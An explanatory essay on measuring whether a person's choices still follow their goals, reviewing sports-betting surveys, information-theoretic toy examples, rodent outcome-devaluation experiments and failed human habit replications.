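# Choices that no longer follow a person's goals: a test for addiction, coercion and capture by AI

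## What it means for a choice to depend on a goal

Goal sensitivity is the degree to which a person's choices would change if their goals changed. The idea comes from the psychology of learning, where researchers distinguish actions an animal takes to get something from responses that a cue triggers regardless of what the animal wants at the time. Addiction researchers use the distinction to study whether drug users still act on their own wishes. Economists and philosophers encounter a version of it when they ask whether a choice reveals what someone really prefers. In all these fields, when a person keeps choosing the same thing regardless of what they want, it is hard to tell whether something else has taken control of the choice or the person is only making a mistake.

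Consider a man who says he wants to save money but bets on football every weekend. His stated goal is what he says he wants, to save. His actual goal is whatever motivates him when he places the bet, whether or not he would admit it, such as the excitement of having money on the match or the hope of winning back last week's losses. His endorsed goal is what he would still want after informed reflection, knowing the odds and with no match about to start. An endorsed goal is close to what economists call a normative preference, which represents a person's real interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts normative preferences with revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what the person does.

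This doesn't show that the man is insincere or that he has lost control of his gambling. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, surveyed 444 frequent sports bettors in the United States and collected their betting account records. More than 80% agreed that betting makes games more enjoyable to watch, so part of the money bought entertainment. But the average participant also expected to break even and lost 7.5 cents for every dollar wagered. That is a mistake, meaning here a choice that fails the person's own goal through false belief, ignorance, noise or poor reasoning. On average, participants remembered their past losses well enough but still expected the future to be different. *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a Stanford IFDM policy brief on the same experiment, reports that a fifth of the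 bettors also said they bet too much, and that the average bettor would pay 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less.

The man in the example could be any of these people. If he bets for fun and talks of saving because his wife is listening, saving isn't his real goal. If he bets because he expects to win, saving may be his real goal, since he sees betting as a way to get money. If he resolves every Monday to stop and gives in every Saturday, both his words and his bets express something real about him, and it isn't obvious which should count.

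Beshears and colleagues work through that last case with numbers. Suppose an investment lowers a person's well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 a little later, and the person gives half weight to everything that isn't happening right now. A month ahead, the loss counts as 2 and the gain as 3, so the investment looks worth making. On the day, the loss counts as the full 4 and the gain still counts as 3, so the person backs out. The person's behaviour reflects two sets of preferences but doesn't show which should take priority. Brown and colleagues treat the long-run preference as the true one, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption and that some economists dispute it.

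Mismatches of this kind are also common. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of the people who meant to take up a healthier behaviour failed to do so. A mismatch alone therefore does not show that something else has taken control of a person's choices.

Words and deeds also can't settle the matter for a more formal reason. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. The paper proves that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. The gambler may love betting and choose competently. He may want to save money and always choose what serves that goal worst. Or his planner may be what the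 paper calls indifferent, producing the same bets whatever the reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these odd pairings are about as simple as any that fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice holds a strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand, and call so that he can win and feel flattered. The same call fits two opposite goals, so we can't tell which one she has without assumptions about how people reason and what they tend to want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans make such assumptions about one another all the time, and largely share them.

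### Changing the goal

The indifferent planner matters most for what follows. The gambler's behaviour shows what he does given the goal he has, but we need to know what he would do with a different one. Goal sensitivity is therefore counterfactual. A choice is sensitive to a goal if it would change were the goal different and the person's beliefs, options and surroundings the same. Psychologists test something like this when they let a rat eat its fill of a food and then check whether it still presses the lever for it. They get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result only by adding an outside assumption, that a full rat wants the food less. This kind of assumption is very safe for rats and food, but less safe when the goal is to save money or to spend less time on a phone.

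*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a related test that varies the world instead of the goal. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A gambler who would stop if bets no longer paid out meets this definition. But he might keep betting after he stopped wanting the winnings, so he could meet this definition and still fail the test that varies the goal.

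Comparing people who want to save with people who don't isn't enough to show that betting depends on that goal, because whatever made their goals differ may also have made their betting differ. A man whose friends all gamble may care less about saving and also bet more, and changing his mind about saving might not change how much he bets. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives the example of an ice-cream shop. In its model, warm weather raises sales and also brings out people in shorts, while advertising raises sales directly. The owner learns more about the day's sales from counting shorts than from knowing whether the shop advertised (0.56 against 0.41 on the paper's scale of information), but handing out shorts would not raise sales.

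*Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Experiments that try to change intentions are more informative. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that, across a range of behaviours, medium-to-large changes in intention were accompanied by only small-to-medium changes in what people did. This does not clearly show low goal sensitivity, because an intention on a questionnaire is a stated goal, and the experiments may have changed what people said without changing their motives.

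### Tea or coffee

In a simple example, a person wants either tea or coffee each morning, with equal probability. An experimenter sets the want directly, so no third factor can affect both the want and the choice. An observer sees only which drink the person takes and tries to infer which one they wanted. Before seeing the choice, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about the want, which is the amount removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

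A noisy chooser takes the right drink 80% of the time, whichever it is. Having seen the cup, the observer is still 80–20 unsure about the want, and the standard formula for the uncertainty that remains gives

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The choice has therefore carried 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the goal.

The next chooser is misinformed. Somebody has swapped the labels on the two jars, and the chooser trusts the labels, so they always get coffee when they want tea and tea when they want coffee. They never get the right drink, but an observer who has noticed the pattern can always tell from the cup which drink they wanted, so the cup carries the full 1 bit.

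Finally, a fixed chooser takes coffee every morning. This person is right half the time, by luck, and the cup carries 0 bits.

So a chooser's success does not show how sensitive his choices are to his goals. The misinformed chooser's choices depend completely on what he wants, yet he gets the worst results of all, well behind the fixed chooser, whose wants make no difference to what he chooses. Correcting the labels would make the misinformed chooser right every morning, but it would not help someone who takes coffee regardless.

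The same figures appear in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a score for how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to the left or the right, at equal odds. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 0.69, or 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores just as high, though the paper suggests that anyone who dislikes this could give such behaviour a negative score. Unlike the tea and coffee example, this one varies where the cheese is but not what the mouse wants. A mouse that followed the smell of cheese out of habit, and would keep doing so after it stopped liking cheese, would therefore get the maximum score.

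The assumption that the goals are "equally likely" also affects the result. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that an information measure of how finely a cause determines its effect isn't well defined until we specify the probability of each state of the cause. If the person wants coffee nine mornings in ten, the misinformed chooser's cup carries only 0.47 bits, because the goal was less uncertain to begin with. The fixed chooser now gets the right drink 90% of the time, still with zero sensitivity, so a habit of ignoring someone's goals can appear to serve them very well if those goals rarely change.

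### Insensitivity without a controller

Zero sensitivity to a person's goals is not a reliable sign that something other than the person is in charge, because some ordinary mistakes produce it too. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the rules for joining their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Unless the employees under the two rules wanted quite different things, the default decided whether at least half of them joined. A person who always accepts the default has no goal sensitivity in that choice. Often the person is procrastinating and means to fill in the form next week. An employer picked the default here, but the same inertia would have held people to a default picked by a coin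 toss. A large enough change of goal, such as a sudden need for cash, might still get them to fill in the form.

Armstrong and Mindermann run into a similar difficulty in defining when an AI system overrides someone's preferences. By their definition, it does so when it puts the person in a situation where his own way of choosing serves those preferences badly. But the definition has no neutral starting point, so a system that merely fails to make a muddled person perfectly rational also counts as overriding his preferences, as they acknowledge.

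Another problem is how to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The fixed coffee drinker may care very little about tea versus coffee and a lot about staying awake. If he wanted an afternoon nap, he might well leave the coffee alone. His choice would then have zero sensitivity to one pair of goals and plenty to another. A figure for goal sensitivity therefore always applies to a particular pair of goals and a particular set of options, but a researcher can still find that a person used to respond to some change of goal and no longer does.

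### Two senses of "controlled"

A cue or mechanism can control a person's choice, as when someone goes to the coffee machine because they saw it, and so can another agent. "Outside control" here refers only to the second case, in which another agent's aims, rather than the person's own, determine what the person chooses, as when someone hands over their wallet because a robber threatens them.

Suppose the fixed chooser takes coffee because the coffee machine stands by the door. If the kettle stood there instead, he would take tea. Now suppose that a café owner who wants to sell coffee has put the machine there. If someone moves it, the owner puts up a sign, cuts the price of coffee or stops stocking tea. The customer behaves the same way in both cases until someone interferes. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*,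 explain the difference by comparing Romeo, who finds a way round a wall to reach Juliet, with iron filings, which stay put when an obstacle blocks their way to a magnet. An agent's intentions make the result robust. Changing only the person's own goals will therefore not reveal a controller. One has to vary the other agent's aims or block its usual means, and see whether the person's choice still follows those aims.

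Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether another agent or something else caused a person's action. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys views on which being subject to another agent's will in itself significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Other philosophers see no relevant difference between a manipulator and any other cause that determines what someone does. Murray and Lombrozo used short stories to test what ordinary people think. In one, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperately want to kill someone, and he knocks a table into a man at breakfast, who dies. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills to avoid being scalded. Across the stories, participants held people less responsible when a manipulator had caused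 their action than when an animal or an object had. The reduction was largest when the manipulator bypassed the person's own reasoning and desires instead of rearranging the surroundings. These judgements are about blame, so they are at best indirect evidence about control.

However, the drugged businessman would pass a test of goal sensitivity, because his choice follows his goal, even though the tourist gave him that goal. When he jumps up from the table, he is doing what he now wants to do, and if the pill had made him want to sleep, he would have slept.

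## Rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want

For most of the twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that a hungry rat pressing a lever for food is trying to get the food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) traces their view to Edward Thorndike, who held in 1911 that a reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this view, the rat presses because it is in the box with the lever, and it need not know that pressing brings food. Edward Tolman and others thought that the rat presses because it expects food. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will press, and their predictions differ only once the rat stops wanting the food.

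The outcome devaluation test makes a reward unwanted, then checks whether the subject still works for it when the reward is withheld. A rat should press the lever less if pressing is a goal-directed action, because such an action depends on knowing what it brings about and wanting that result now. The rat should keep pressing if it does so out of habit, because a cue triggers a habit whether or not the rat still wants the result.

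### How the test works

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other type free, whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one type of pellet, until they refused it. For some rats this was the type they had worked for, and for others it was the free type. When the experimenters put the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*.

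The free food controls for the general effects of illness. Both groups had been sick and had learned to dislike one food, so a weak stomach or a dislike of the whole box would have affected them equally. The lever was absent during the illness, so the rats could not associate pressing itself with nausea.

Withholding food in the final test matters most. If pressing had still produced the disliked pellets, even a rat pressing purely out of habit would have pressed less after getting one, because the disgusting pellet would have weakened the habit directly. The experimenters would have seen the same drop in a rat that knew what the lever did. When no pellets come, the rat gets no such feedback, so it can press less than the control rats only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting.

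Experimenters usually run another test afterwards, in which pressing the lever delivers food again. They do this to check that the devaluation worked, because a rat that kept pressing might never have learned to dislike the pellets. Adams and Dickinson used this check to confirm that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

An experimenter can let the animal eat its fill of the food that the lever used to produce just before the test, instead of making it ill, and on another day let it fill up on a different food. The animal is equally full both times, but it is tired of the lever's food only on the day it ate that food.

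Reducing an animal's hunger is not always enough, however. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their unrewarded pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. Apparently a rat has to find out that the food is less enjoyable when it is less hungry. Until then, it may keep pressing out of ignorance rather than habit. Feeding the animal the earned food itself before the test largely avoids this problem, because the animal tastes the food as it fills up.

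### How training changes the result

Nelson describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards, one for each lever press, with rats that had earned 500. Adams then paired the food with nausea and tested the rats with the food turned off. The rats with 100 rewards pressed significantly less than control rats that still liked the food, but the rats with 500 pressed about as much as their controls. When Adams turned the food back on, both groups with an aversion pressed less than the controls. The rats with 500 rewards did dislike the food, but this affected their pressing only when food followed it.

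Adams's other experiments show that the number of presses can't fully explain why the action became a habit. Rats that pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards remained sensitive to devaluation if he packed the training into two days, but not if he spread it over ten. In another experiment, he gave some rats most of their food free while the lever was out of reach. These rats made as few rewarded presses as a lightly trained group but got as much food as a heavily trained one, and they were also insensitive to devaluation.

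Whether rats keep pressing also depends on how presses earn food. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, or food comes after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave rats two sessions of 30 rewards each on one schedule or the other. Only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation. This difference remained when the experimenters matched the schedules for the chance that a press produced food, or for the time between rewards.

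Suppose an interval schedule makes food available an average of 30 seconds after the last pellet. A rat that presses 20 times a minute, at random moments, takes about 3 more seconds to collect the food, so it gets about 1.8 pellets a minute. If it presses 40 times a minute, it gets about 1.9. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in ten, the same increase in pressing would take it from 2 pellets a minute to 4. A rat on a ratio schedule therefore gets much better evidence that its pressing brings food.

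Dickinson also used this difference to explain overtraining. On his account, behaviour becomes a habit when the animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. An interval schedule keeps that correlation low from the start. Even on a ratio schedule, a rat trained for long enough settles into a steady pace, so it no longer experiences how slowing down or speeding up changes the amount of food it gets.

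### Two systems

Dickinson combined this account with a theory of two systems, one that uses knowledge of what an action produces and one that links cues to responses. In Perez and Dickinson's mathematical version, the two systems add together, and the tendency to press depends on

I × g + h,

where g is the strength of the goal-directed system, h is the strength of the habit, and I is the present value of the food, set at 1 if the animal wants it and 0 if it doesn't. Complete devaluation therefore removes g and leaves h untouched. This fits a detail of the 1983 experiment. After devaluation the ratio-trained rats didn't stop pressing altogether, but fell to about the level of the interval-trained rats. If both groups had equally strong habits and only the ratio-trained rats had a goal-directed component on top, this is what we should expect. It also means that an animal can pass the test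 and still be acting partly out of habit.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, make a similar distinction. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose. A model-free learner stores only a running average of the reward that each action has earned in each situation. In the simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, food is worth 1 until the experimenter poisons it, and −1 afterwards. A model-based learner that knows of the change can recalculate at once. A model-free learner keeps its old average until it presses the lever and gets the poisoned food, but it needs less computation and can act faster. Perez and Dickinson think the standard versions of both are incomplete, because they make behaviour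 depend on the chance that an action is rewarded, and the 1983 experiment found a difference between reward schedules even when that chance was the same.

Researchers also disagree about what happens to the goal-directed system after long training. In Perez and Dickinson's model, g shrinks as the habit grows. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, argues that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it, because unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can bring it back. Experiments on the brain support Bouton. Nelson cites Coutureau and Killcross, who switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats and found them sensitive to devaluation again.

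### A recent demonstration in mice

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, repeated the test with 27 mice. They held the mice's heads still, which should let researchers follow the same brain cells while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a diluted chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. After learning to press, they moved to interval schedules. One group then spent two daily one-hour sessions on a 30-second schedule, and the other spent seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour it had earned and on another day the other flavour. It then had ten minutes with the lever and no reward.

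The mice with two sessions pressed significantly less after filling up on the earned flavour. The mice with seven sessions showed no detectable difference between the two days (p = 0.63). That result alone would be weak evidence of habit, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real drop. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, for example, treats a non-significant drop among 20 ordinary mice (p = 0.17) as consistent with habit. Manusky and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also compared the two groups directly and found that devaluation affected them differently (p < 0.0001).

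They then tested whether the mice responded to a change in contingency, the causal link between an action and its result. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the 20-second wait, so a mouse got the most drink by not pressing. The mice with less training cut back. The overtrained mice pressed more than the less-trained group and so received fewer rewards. They still pressed at a high rate in a short unrewarded test the next day.

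In another experiment, with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to habits. They gave the drug only for the tests, after the habit had formed. Overtrained mice given the drug pressed less for the devalued drink and learned not to press when pressing delayed the reward. Since the devaluation test gave the mice no chance to relearn what the lever did, they must still have known.

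### How reliably overtraining produces habits

Researchers often judge computational models of habit by whether they reproduce this effect of long training, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and people. Many rodent studies have replicated it, and González and de Brugada (2026) report a similar pattern for learned responses to flavours, which resisted devaluation after long training but not after short training. But many other attempts at replication have failed, including some that used far more training than Adams did.

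Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats learning about several actions and rewards were still sensitive to devaluation after extended training. Perez and Dickinson cite a 2010 study by Jonkman and colleagues in which rats stayed sensitive throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, rats learned a sequence of actions over 20 or 60 days, and the two groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were insensitive at first and became sensitive with more training.

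Bouton's laboratory found one likely reason for the mixed results. Its rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and they were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. With the usual method, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit. But these rats earned food in only about half of the tones. When the experimenters made every tone bring at least one reward, without changing the total number of rewards, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable. This explanation is incomplete, because rats formed habits with both predictable and unpredictable rewards when the cue was the lever sliding into the box.

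In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues varied how quickly rewards came and how many the rats received in total. In each of the first two experiments, 24 rats worked two levers in turn for different foods over 15 sessions. Rats on a rich schedule, with food available every 15 seconds on average, formed a habit after about 1,400 rewards. Rats on a lean schedule of 90 seconds remained goal-directed after about 470. When Hu and colleagues swapped the totals, both groups were goal-directed. In these two experiments, then, rats formed a habit only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. However, in an earlier single-lever experiment that Hu and colleagues also describe, the rats on the richer schedule were the goal-directed ones after moderate training.

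*Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* finds that the level of food restriction affects mice's behaviour at least as much as the reward schedule does. Overtraining can clearly produce habits in rodents, but the amount of training alone doesn't predict whether a habit will form. The effect has been harder still to produce in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times and failed, as they report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

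### What controls the pressing

When an overtrained rat does keep pressing, its pressing has little or no goal sensitivity with respect to whether it still wants the food. The surroundings seem to have much more influence. Bouton reports that a habit weakens when experimenters test the rat in a different box.

However, the rat isn't under outside control. The experimenters built the lever and chose the schedule that produced the habit, but the pressing doesn't follow their aims either. When Manusky and colleagues rewarded mice for leaving the lever alone, the overtrained mice kept pressing it.

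Habits usually aren't disorders either. Nelson gives the example of someone who switches on the light when entering a dark room, and may do so even when the switch is broken. The habit is then a slight nuisance, but the rest of the time it lets the person get light without having to think about it. A rat whose food is still good benefits in the same way, because it gets fed and can attend to other things. If the food does go bad, experience can still weaken the habit. Even Adams's overtrained rats pressed less once the lever started giving them the pellets they disliked.

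## Healthy people who keep working for a devalued reward

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training could turn a person's key presses into a habit, as it can a rat's lever presses. Nobody had shown this in healthy people before. Other researchers have since tried and failed to repeat the result. They disagree about why so many people in these experiments keep working for a reward that the experimenters tried to make unwanted.

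De Wit and colleagues describe the procedure as follows. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched abstract patterns on a screen. During one pattern, pressing a certain key could earn M&Ms, and during another, a different key could earn Fritos corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and people could press as often as they liked. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which now earned nothing. The people with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, while those with three days kept pressing for both.

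### Five failures to induce habits

De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016. From the size of the 2009 effect, they calculated that 16 people would be enough to find it again. They tested between 43 and 74 people in each experiment.

In one experiment, 74 students in Cambridge learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which pressing the left pedal would prevent. The right side worked the same way. Some students had two training trials with each warning and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist would receive no more shocks. On average, students then pressed the pedal for the disconnected side 74% less and the other pedal 2% less. The length of training made no detectable difference.

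Another version, with 72 people, used a loud noise in one ear instead of a shock. People who had 48 trials with each warning seemed a little less sensitive to devaluation than people who had four. But a third group, which had 96 trials, was no less sensitive than the group with four. If repetition had been building a habit, the group with the most practice should have been the least sensitive. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reports that five times as much training in avoiding something unpleasant did not make responding more habitual, though all the training was in a single session.

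De Wit and colleagues then tried a task meant to catch people acting before they think. Over three days, 43 people in Amsterdam learned which of two keys to press for each symbol to earn a coin. They saw two of the symbols 160 times each and two others 32 times each. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash, after which some coins would lose them points. Each symbol appeared for one second, and people had to press only for coins that had kept their value. They made mistakes about as often with the symbols they had practised for three days as with those practised for one. Everyone saw both sets of symbols, so differences between people in how easily they form habits can't have hidden an effect of longer practice.

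The last two experiments repeated the 2009 procedure outside the scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. By the time of the test, New Yorkers with three days of training had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for those with one day. Both groups slowed down for the snack they had filled up on and sped up for the other. The extra training made no difference in Amsterdam either.

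### Do habits form within a day?

Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, report a larger attempt in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022). Four laboratories registered their analysis in advance and tested more than 300 people with a sweet and a salty snack. None found a significant effect of training. When Pool and colleagues combined these results with the earlier ones, devaluation changed people's pressing by 0.54 standard units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. Habit theory predicts a difference in this direction, but one this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23).

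The scanner might have affected the 2009 result, since it is noisy, strange and perhaps stressful. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues therefore tested 123 people in a scanner, about four times as many as in the original experiment, and found no effect of training either (*Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, 2023).

On average, people stayed goal-directed however long they trained, but individuals differed widely. Pool and colleagues calculated how much more each person's pressing had dropped for the devalued snack than for the other one. Someone acting on what they want should have a clearly positive score, and someone acting from habit should score about zero. The scores fell into two clusters. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, reported that about a third of the participants were sensitive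 to the devaluation, while the rest pressed about equally for both snacks. Gera and colleagues found a similar split, with most people insensitive whether they had trained for one day or three.

Both teams concluded that the task may instill habits too quickly to test the effect of longer training. If most people form a habit on the first day, two more days of training add little, and comparing the groups will show no difference. In an unplanned analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that stress might explain who forms a habit quickly. People who reported little worry and anxiety seemed goal-directed after short training and habitual after long training, while more anxious people already seemed habitual after short training.

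### Replacing snacks with money

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a less surprising explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test. They might have planned to eat it later, thought that earning more meant doing well in the experiment, or pressed because there was nothing else to do. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home.

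To reduce these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 participants, all students in Málaga, pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which raised their final payment. Fifty-five did two blocks of training in one day, and 52 did twelve blocks over three days. A message then told them that, because of a crisis, one of the two, such as gold, would lose them money from then on. The participants rated how pleasant they found each outcome, from −5 to 5, and then pressed the keys again in a test without rewards.

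Training again made no significant difference to how much devaluation changed people's pressing (p = 0.17). Both groups pressed far less for the outcome that now cost them money. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that everyone would fall into a single, goal-directed cluster, but the scores again formed two. This time the sensitive cluster was the larger one, with 71 people against 36 in the less sensitive cluster. Even those 36 mostly pressed less for the devalued outcome, and their average score was about the same as that of the people classed as sensitive in the earlier replications.

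More training also went with more sensitivity, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. The sensitive cluster included 31 of the 55 people with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days. Even if habits had already reached full strength on the first day, more training should have made no difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people who knew the task better were less likely to be confused by the announcement.

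The ratings support this. People in the less sensitive cluster found the devalued outcome considerably more pleasant than people in the sensitive cluster did, while the two clusters liked the other outcome about equally. Across all 107 people, those who rated the two outcomes further apart changed their pressing more (rank correlation 0.32).

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the snack experiments and found the same relationship, though weaker, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. In Gera and colleagues' data, the people classed as insensitive still found the devalued snack more pleasant than other participants did. In Pool and colleagues' data, they seemed instead to have lost interest in the other snack as well, although this difference did not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who has lost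 interest in both snacks will press about equally for each, and so score near zero without having a habit. People can be full and still want more M&Ms, and how much their hunger had fallen did not predict their pressing in either data set.

These reanalyses were not part of the registered plan, and the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. The new experiment changed both the kind of reward and the way of devaluing it, and it had no comparison group that ate snacks. It therefore shows that failed devaluation explains some of the apparent habits, but not what share of them.

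### Checking that the goal changed

Measuring goal sensitivity requires observing a person under two different goals. If someone still wants the corn chips after the meal, their goal hasn't changed, so even a goal-directed person would keep pressing steadily.

In Perez and Dickinson's model, a person's tendency to press is I × g + h, where I is the snack's value to them. The formula shows why someone who still wants the snack can be hard to tell from someone acting out of habit. Suppose one person has no habit (g = 10, h = 0), and eating the snack lowers I from 1 to 0.8. Their tendency to press falls from 10 to 8. Another person has a strong habit (g = 2, h = 8) and stops wanting the snack altogether, so I falls from 1 to 0. Their tendency to press also falls from 10 to 8. The test gives both people the same score, and only a separate measure of how much each still wants the snack could tell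 them apart.

The snack experiments did include such a measure, and the average rating of the devalued snack fell significantly. But an average can fall a long way while many people's ratings stay the same. If half of a group goes from a rating of 8 to 0 and the other half stays at 8, the average drops to 4 and the devaluation seems to have worked well. This is a problem mainly when researchers go on to say which individuals have habits, as both teams did, rather than only drawing conclusions about the average.

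Scores can also mislead when people pressed little during training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their less sensitive cluster who never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. Their rate in training had been so low that it had almost no room to fall.

Other experiments also suggest that letting people eat their fill is a weak way to change what they want. In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) had 41 people play stockbrokers who earned three fictional currencies by pressing three buttons. Seeing the emblem of a company that traded in one currency made people press more for that currency. When the experimenters announced that the currency was now worthless, the company's emblem lost this effect. In an earlier experiment with popcorn and Smarties, people ate their fill instead, and the cues still worked. Eder and colleagues also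 describe an experiment that spoiled lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. The cue for lemonade stopped working when people had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they could put it off.

Using money as the reward adds another complication, because the students in Málaga presumably wanted to be paid both before and after the announcement. Only the value of gold as a means to that goal changed. A student who missed the announcement and kept collecting gold was acting on a false belief that rereading the message would have corrected.

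### The best evidence that the tasks create habits

Researchers who think that these tasks do create habits can reply that the students in Málaga had habits too, but suppressed them. In the money experiment, the message that gold now costs money could have prompted them to stop and think, which can help people override a habit. Filling up on a snack devalues it more gradually and less explicitly, which is one reason de Wit and colleagues thought that this method might be more likely to reveal habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues answer that some of the experiments that found stronger habits after more training also devalued rewards by instruction. But those experiments put people under time pressure, so instructions may still help people suppress a habit when they have time.

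The best evidence on this side comes from an experiment that checked whether the devaluation had worked for each participant. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, scanned people while they swiped left or right on a trackball to collect gold and silver coins. After 20 blocks of training, the researchers told participants that the piggy bank for one type of coin was full. Participants then had ten seconds to pick ten coins from a display of both types, and the researchers excluded anyone who picked fewer than eight of the type that still counted. Everyone who remained had just shown that they understood the change and preferred the coins that still had value.

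In the final test, participants swiped freely for 90 seconds with the coins hidden and no feedback. Many swiped almost entirely for the coin that still counted, but many others swiped about equally in both directions. Johri and colleagues classed 66 of the 144 healthy participants (46%) as habitual, which is probably too many for failed devaluation to explain.

Johri and colleagues could also predict, somewhat better than chance, which group a person would end up in from brain activity during training, before any devaluation. They used activity in the posterior putamen, a region that earlier research had linked to habits. The prediction was right 63% of the time in the first 108 healthy participants, compared with about half for guessing. It also worked above chance in the other 36 and in 55 psychiatric patients. If people had merely got confused at the end of the experiment, their earlier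 activity in a region linked to habits would not be expected to differ.

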